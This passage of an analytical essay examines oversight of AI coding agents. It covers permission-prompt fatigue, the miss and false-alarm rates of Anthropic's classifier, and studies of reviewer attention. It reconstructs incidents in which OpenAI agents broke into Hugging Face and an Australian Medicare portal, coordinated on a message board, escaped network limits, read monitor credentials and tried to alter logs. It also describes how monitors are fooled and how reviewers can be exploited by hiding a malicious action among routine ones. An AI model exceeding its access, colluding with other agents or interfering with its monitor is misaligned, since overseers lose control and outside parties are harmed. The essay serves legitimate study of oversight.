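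Reading 100 prompts properly, at 33 seconds each, would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the shortest kind. A programmer who has to answer that many every day is unlikely to keep spending nearly an hour on them.

### False alarms and misses in the automatic check

In March, Anthropic published the false-alarm and miss rates of its own classifier. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent and a miss rate of 6.6 percent. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the second stage raised misses from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

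The 17 percent corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6 percent, and the post does not explain why. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might be worse at catching those.

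Nobody has published a base rate for dangerous actions, so the table assumes that 1 in 1,000 actions that reach the classifier is dangerous. It applies the measured error rates to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. For comparison, the last row uses the volunteers' error rates with the shortest prompt, although people would probably do worse with so few dangerous actions.

| Who or what decides | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
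|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 7 | about 8,500 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 400 | 17% |
| Person with a short prompt | 45 | 55 | about 8,300 | 0.5% |

The second stage lets through about ten more dangerous actions and avoids about 8,100 false alarms. It is worth having if one miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. That is clearly the case when a false alarm delays the agent by a few seconds and a miss deletes a test file, but it may not be when a miss deletes a company's customer records. The figure of 780 also depends on the assumed base rate. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the second stage would avoid only about 77 false alarms for each extra miss.

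With both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.4 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 98 percent would be mistaken. If Claude Code showed every block to the user, the user would soon have the same reasons to ignore them that a nurse has to ignore alarms from a loose sensor. Reporting the blocks to the agent instead avoids this problem.

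It also means that a block alone is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10 percent chance of at least one block even if the agent did nothing dangerous. Someone would have to look at the blocked actions to tell whether they were dangerous.

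#### When the fallback would help

Falling back to a person after three alarms in a row should produce few random false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three checks. But an agent may try the same harmless action in three ways and trigger the same error each time, so most of the alarms that reach the user could still be false.

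The fallback is weaker protection against an agent that tries several dangerous routes to the same goal. If the classifier missed each attempt independently 17 percent of the time, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one of the first three got through before the user was alerted. Independence is again doubtful, since in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. If the classifier misreads such a request as permission, the agent's first attempt may succeed, and it will not need to try again.

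#### Harder tests

The miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed 81 percent of unsafe actions. They attribute the difference from the 17 percent figure to a different workload and do not consider the two results contradictory.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of these attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the shared attacks, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Including withheld attacks makes this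 better evidence than a test on familiar attacks alone, but Anthropic warns that the 7 percent miss rate does not apply to real use.

Another test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check works, because the attacks almost never succeeded without it either. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all the attacks.

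Willison suggested a harder case, in which an attacker's instructions could tell the agent to download test files with a package that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command would look like ordinary preparation for a test, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. A person reading the command would also have trouble recognizing the attack.

### Why approving almost everything is ambiguous

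Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The March post gave 93 percent. Anthropic considers rates this high a sign that many users click without reading, which it called approval fatigue in its response to a consultation by the American standards agency NIST. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Perplexity, another AI company, raised the same concern.

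The approval rate can't show whether they are right. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of prompts and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 percent. Real users refuse more often than either, presumably in some cases for reasons other than danger, such as preferring another approach.

Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of prompts that users refuse with the 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans for a task that they reject. This shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent, but the two rates would differ greatly even if users read everything with equal care. A plan sets out what to build, and there are many reasons to want a different one, while most single commands are steps towards something the user has already requested.

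Users' settings are more convincing evidence that they find the prompts a burden. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Sorkin described people similarly disconnecting warning systems in locomotives and aircraft. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

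People who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still be supervising it. Another Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong, as air traffic controllers do before the conflict alert sounds. The approval rate does not count these interruptions, and we can't tell from them how many dangerous actions the users missed.

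### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

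This measure is more relevant than an approval rate because it counts harm, and the users had real work at stake. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two arrangements were equally safe. Suppose each arrangement has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm, and the safety system flags all ten in each. If it flags 160 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones in total, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Auto mode could have more harmless flagged sessions if, for example, attempts that the classifier blocked also led to flags.

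Users also choose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Those who work on live databases may prefer to approve each command, which would give manual sessions more opportunities for serious harm. Equally, people may switch to auto mode for long, ambitious tasks, which would give auto sessions more. Randomly assigning the default to new users and grading a random sample of all their sessions would remove much of this bias, though serious harm may be so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

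### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor for the coding agents its staff use had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, few enough that a small team could investigate them.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. Perhaps no agent did anything that serious, or perhaps the monitor could not recognise it, just as FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarms while its power lines failed. Employees can report misbehaviour they notice, and comparing their reports with the alerts would reveal some of the monitor's misses, but not those that employees also missed.

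Reviewers could read a random sample of the runs that set off no alert, but even if they found no misbehaviour in 10,000 runs, there could still be up to 3,000 missed cases in every ten million. Staging misbehaviour, as airports do with images of weapons, would give a hit rate much faster, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to stage.

### Whether to ask people less often

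If people approve dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, asking them about fewer actions might make the agent safer. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automatic guard scored 125 actions for risk, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20 percent.

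| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action for review was less safe than sending about two-thirds, because the reviewer used up attention on harmless actions. An attacker could exploit this by placing a malicious action after many routine ones. With a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews and a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

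The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17 percent and Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest. If real reviewers miss most dangerous commands even when fresh, sending them fewer prompts can only help a little. A single author judged that two-thirds of the simulated actions should have gone to a person, so the best share to send in real work could be far lower. The simulation is useful for showing that more review can be worse, but its percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings.

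*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the amount of review to how busy the person is. On a submarine, the equipment could estimate this from the number of nearby vessels and how often the boat has recently manoeuvred, then hold back low-value alerts during demanding periods. Conklin, Gao and North call the idea a hypothesis and have not yet tested whether such signals predict how well people review.

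An experiment with real people gives less reason to think that fewer prompts alone would help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

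For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and sent the other ten to people for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. Its hit rate was 100 percent and 70 percent of its alarms were true, which is excellent by the usual measures. People still approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every prompt. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly told the agent to ask, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

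Some of those approvals were probably sensible, so the 46 percent overstates how often the alarm failed to protect people. For example, more than 80 percent of people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. The day was too short to test the kind of fatigue that Turan simulated, because even the group with the most prompts had only 18.

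## AI agent incidents and the response to alerts

Experiments that measure how often people refuse a staged command don't show how a company responds to a real alarm about its own agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report includes a history of the alerts before and after the break-in.

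### Eight weeks of signals

The table follows the account that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of disallowed internet access | Testing and training continue |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool flags network scanning inside the research environment | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
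| 5 July | An alert follows the breakdown of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, take the service offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | None | Evaluations resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an intruder has broken in | The next day, OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
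| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, links the two incidents and blocks the evaluation |

The agents had internet access again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period starts after the first three signals and ends before the alert of 19 July, so what we know about how staff handled the alerts comes from OpenAI.

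### Which link failed

People or monitoring tools noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in. But detection failed after the evaluations resumed, and OpenAI describes no alert for 12 days. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI acknowledged in a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that these monitors did not run on the evaluations involved.

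Responders on 27 June misinterpreted the evidence they had. They had traced the scanning to the right evaluation and knew that the agents were using an improvised message board, yet on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain why. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so responders could have taken the network scanning for part of the task, just as a security analyst might attribute a scan to an administrator.

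The response on 5 July is harder to excuse, because by then responders had evidence that someone had taken over an internal service. They repaired the flaw, reported it to the software's developer and rebuilt the service. In Stanton's terms, they corrected the fault before they had finished investigating its cause. They knew how the agents got administrator access, but apparently not why agents taking a test were behaving like intruders. The agents found another route within about a day of the restart.

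Part of the problem was that the information didn't reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the agents exchanging messages in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the message board. Similarly, in Ohio in 2003, the pages about failed servers went to the IT staff and not to the people running the grid.

There is less evidence that anyone lacked the authority to stop a run. OpenAI describes no case in which someone wanted to end one and could not get permission. But the on-call staff only gave advice, which leaves open who would have decided. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so the rules were probably unclear at the time.

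The main failure therefore seems to have been one of interpretation, and restarting the evaluations on 7 July probably mattered more than letting one run continue on 27 June. Stopping that run would have left others going. The agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that ran after the restart, so they could not have done so in July if OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until somebody explained the earlier behaviour.

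This judgment has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms, and if scanning alerts came daily during hacking tests, dismissing one is less surprising. Still, stopping a test does little harm. If a break-in is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 1 in 1,000.

OpenAI accepted less blame in its technical report than in its summary post. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it wrote "should" instead of "could". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out the difference.

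### Whether the production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the claim suggests.

Some of these safeguards are classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI reports that these classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, which is unsurprising because the whole test consists of hacking. A classifier that flags every ExploitGym run would not have helped anyone tell an agent doing its assigned exercise from an agent attacking another company.

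A more relevant safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs tested. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested, how it chose them or how many harmless actions the second model would have flagged. Even if it missed some dangerous actions, flagging one serious action early might have been enough, if someone had then stopped the run.

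In another preliminary result, OpenAI found that its product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of the original level. This result concerns preventing the behaviour, not whether an alarm would have sounded.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so replaying the same incident is an easy test. IT Brief describes a similar test of other revised controls, in which OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions where a model had misbehaved. The controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

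Even if the claim is right, a page to the security team would have prevented the break-in only if the team had acted on it. Responders had already dealt with alerts 14 days and six days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Some agents wrote in their chain of thought that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, which might have persuaded responders more than a network scan would. But OpenAI's replay tested only the monitor, so it could not establish whether the team would have acted.

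### The Medicare portal and the September training run

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian prime minister said that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

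OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while investigating misbehaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. No alarm led to the discovery. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released by the Australian government, describes a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

Discovery took 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 30 to tell the Australians. It emailed a public address for security tip-offs at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. A daily check may be adequate for ordinary tip-offs, but OpenAI knew that this one concerned a break-in by its own agent and could have telephoned.

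The incident on 20 September had nearly the opposite pattern. An agent in a training run was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

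According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. People may have assumed the alert was not serious because the automatic system did not act, much as operators in Ohio assumed the grid was healthy because their alarms were silent. A human backup is weaker if that person relies on the automatic system to judge whether an alert is serious.

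OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found similar attempts that the monitoring had not flagged. This needs confirmation because the article confuses two incidents from July. If it is true, the monitoring missed several attempts besides the one that set off the 15-minute alert.

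The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded faster to an incident on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

| Incident | How the organisation running the agent found out | Time to discovery | Time to respond |
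|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | An alert about other activity, then a comparison of credentials with Hugging Face | 9 days | 5.5 hours from the alert to the first stops |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | A review of old runs | 54 days | 30 days to notify the Australian government |
| UK evaluation, 28 July | An alert about data transfers | Not published | About 1 hour to contain |
| Training run, 20 September | An alert from the monitoring system | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours to stop the run |

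The table includes only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI's agents also spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, and outside researchers reported it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Undiscovered incidents would have the longest detection times, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is.

### Why agents are harder to monitor than boilers

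Alarms on AI agents have few of the advantages of alarms on boilers. A boiler has a pressure gauge, a known safe limit and a relief valve. Engineers have plenty of experience of how boilers fail, and the gauge works the same way whatever the boiler is heating.

#### No fixed limit

Nobody can list in advance every harmful thing an agent might do. The same action may also be acceptable in one task and dangerous in another, as with the network scan on 27 June.

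One engineering response is to have a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and look for broad kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI now requires this for training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. The quick alert on 20 September is probably the best public evidence that such monitoring can work on unfamiliar behaviour, but it is only one success, and OpenAI has not published the system's false alarm rate.

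Another approach is to plant something that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake password. Any use of it is suspicious, so the designer doesn't have to predict what the agent will try to do. OpenAI says it is adding such tripwires but has reported no results. Tripwires miss any agent that does its damage without coming across one.

#### An unknown base rate

A boiler's owner can look up how often boilers of that type fail, but the rate of agent incidents is uncertain because companies are still finding incidents from months ago. The usual remedy is to search old logs, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach, but a search also misses some incidents, so it gives only a minimum count.

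Two independent searches would give a better estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find ten in the same logs, including five that the company also found. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, and the total is roughly 40. If both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, the true number is higher. This method would require companies to give outsiders wide access to their logs. For the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week.

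The base rate also changes. OpenAI found that one training run for the main model in the Hugging Face incident had made the model try to probe its surroundings more often as the run went on. A threshold that suited the model in May might have been wrong by July.

The base rate varies between tasks too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. A higher base rate justifies a lower alarm threshold, so OpenAI could monitor agents on apparently impossible tasks more strictly, or end those runs sooner, without creating more false alarms elsewhere.

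#### Damage before anyone looks

Agents work fast. Much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 19 July, between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems.

In response, OpenAI requires responders to pause the activity when the most severe alerts arrive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule would have made pausing the default, provided that the alert counted as severe.

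The rule would probably have helped on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. With another 30 minutes to decide, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at around 14:43. But on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, stopping the run took five times as long as the limit. OpenAI may not have classed that alert as severe enough for the rule to apply.

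Half an hour is also far too long to respond to an action that takes seconds. The engineering solution is an automatic block, and agents are good candidates for one by Bainbridge's standard because pausing a single evaluation is simple and causes little disruption. Pausing all of a company's training is harder and more disruptive, and OpenAI has described its pauses as costly. OpenAI's stated goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

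The failure on 20 September shows that a shutdown mechanism, like an alarm, can be broken without anyone noticing. The remedy is to test it regularly, as ships did with their radio alarms. Engineers could start a harmless run, set off the alert on purpose and check that the run stops. OpenAI is introducing automated tests of its controls, but it has not said how often it tests the shutdown.

#### A monitor that resembles the agent

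If a company builds the monitor from a model similar to the agent, both may make the same mistakes. Nobody has published how often this happened in these incidents, but one episode suggests how it could. An agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. A monitor with the same weakness might have done the same and approved the action. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own classifier were similar mistakes about permission.

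OpenAI recommends several independent controls, so that an agent would have to get past all of them. After the September incident, it added blocks at two separate layers of the network, either of which would have been enough to stop the incident. The benefit of having several controls depends on their failing for different reasons.

The alert history gives some support for using different kinds of sensor. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July concerned network and account activity, the one on 5 July followed a service breakdown, and the British one concerned data transfers. None of these alerts depended on judging what an agent intended, so an agent's misunderstanding of its permissions was unlikely to affect them. However, OpenAI describes no alert from these ordinary sensors while the agents were inside Hugging Face, so such sensors can't replace a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning.

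#### An agent that can reach its monitor

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets the agents read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent, unlike a boiler, may be able to interfere with the system that monitors it. The standard safeguard is to keep the monitor and its records on separate systems that the agent cannot change. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter records affected the logs its monitors use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI may have missed other attempts.

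### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

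Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This awareness is sensible but probably a weak safeguard by itself, since several hours of practice did not eliminate complacency in Bailey and Scerbo's experiment. The law adds a stronger safeguard for some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, by requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

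The power to stop a system is more concrete, and another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But OpenAI's responders could apparently have had the run stopped on 27 June and saw no need to. Article 14 sets no time limit for a decision and no rule for what should happen while the overseer is unsure. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to fill that gap.

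The article would not have applied to the Hugging Face evaluations in any case, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The Next Web points out a similar gap in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. That duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only.

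High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. A programmer's agent does not become high-risk just because it can delete files. Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026, but an amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it will apply from 2 August 2028.
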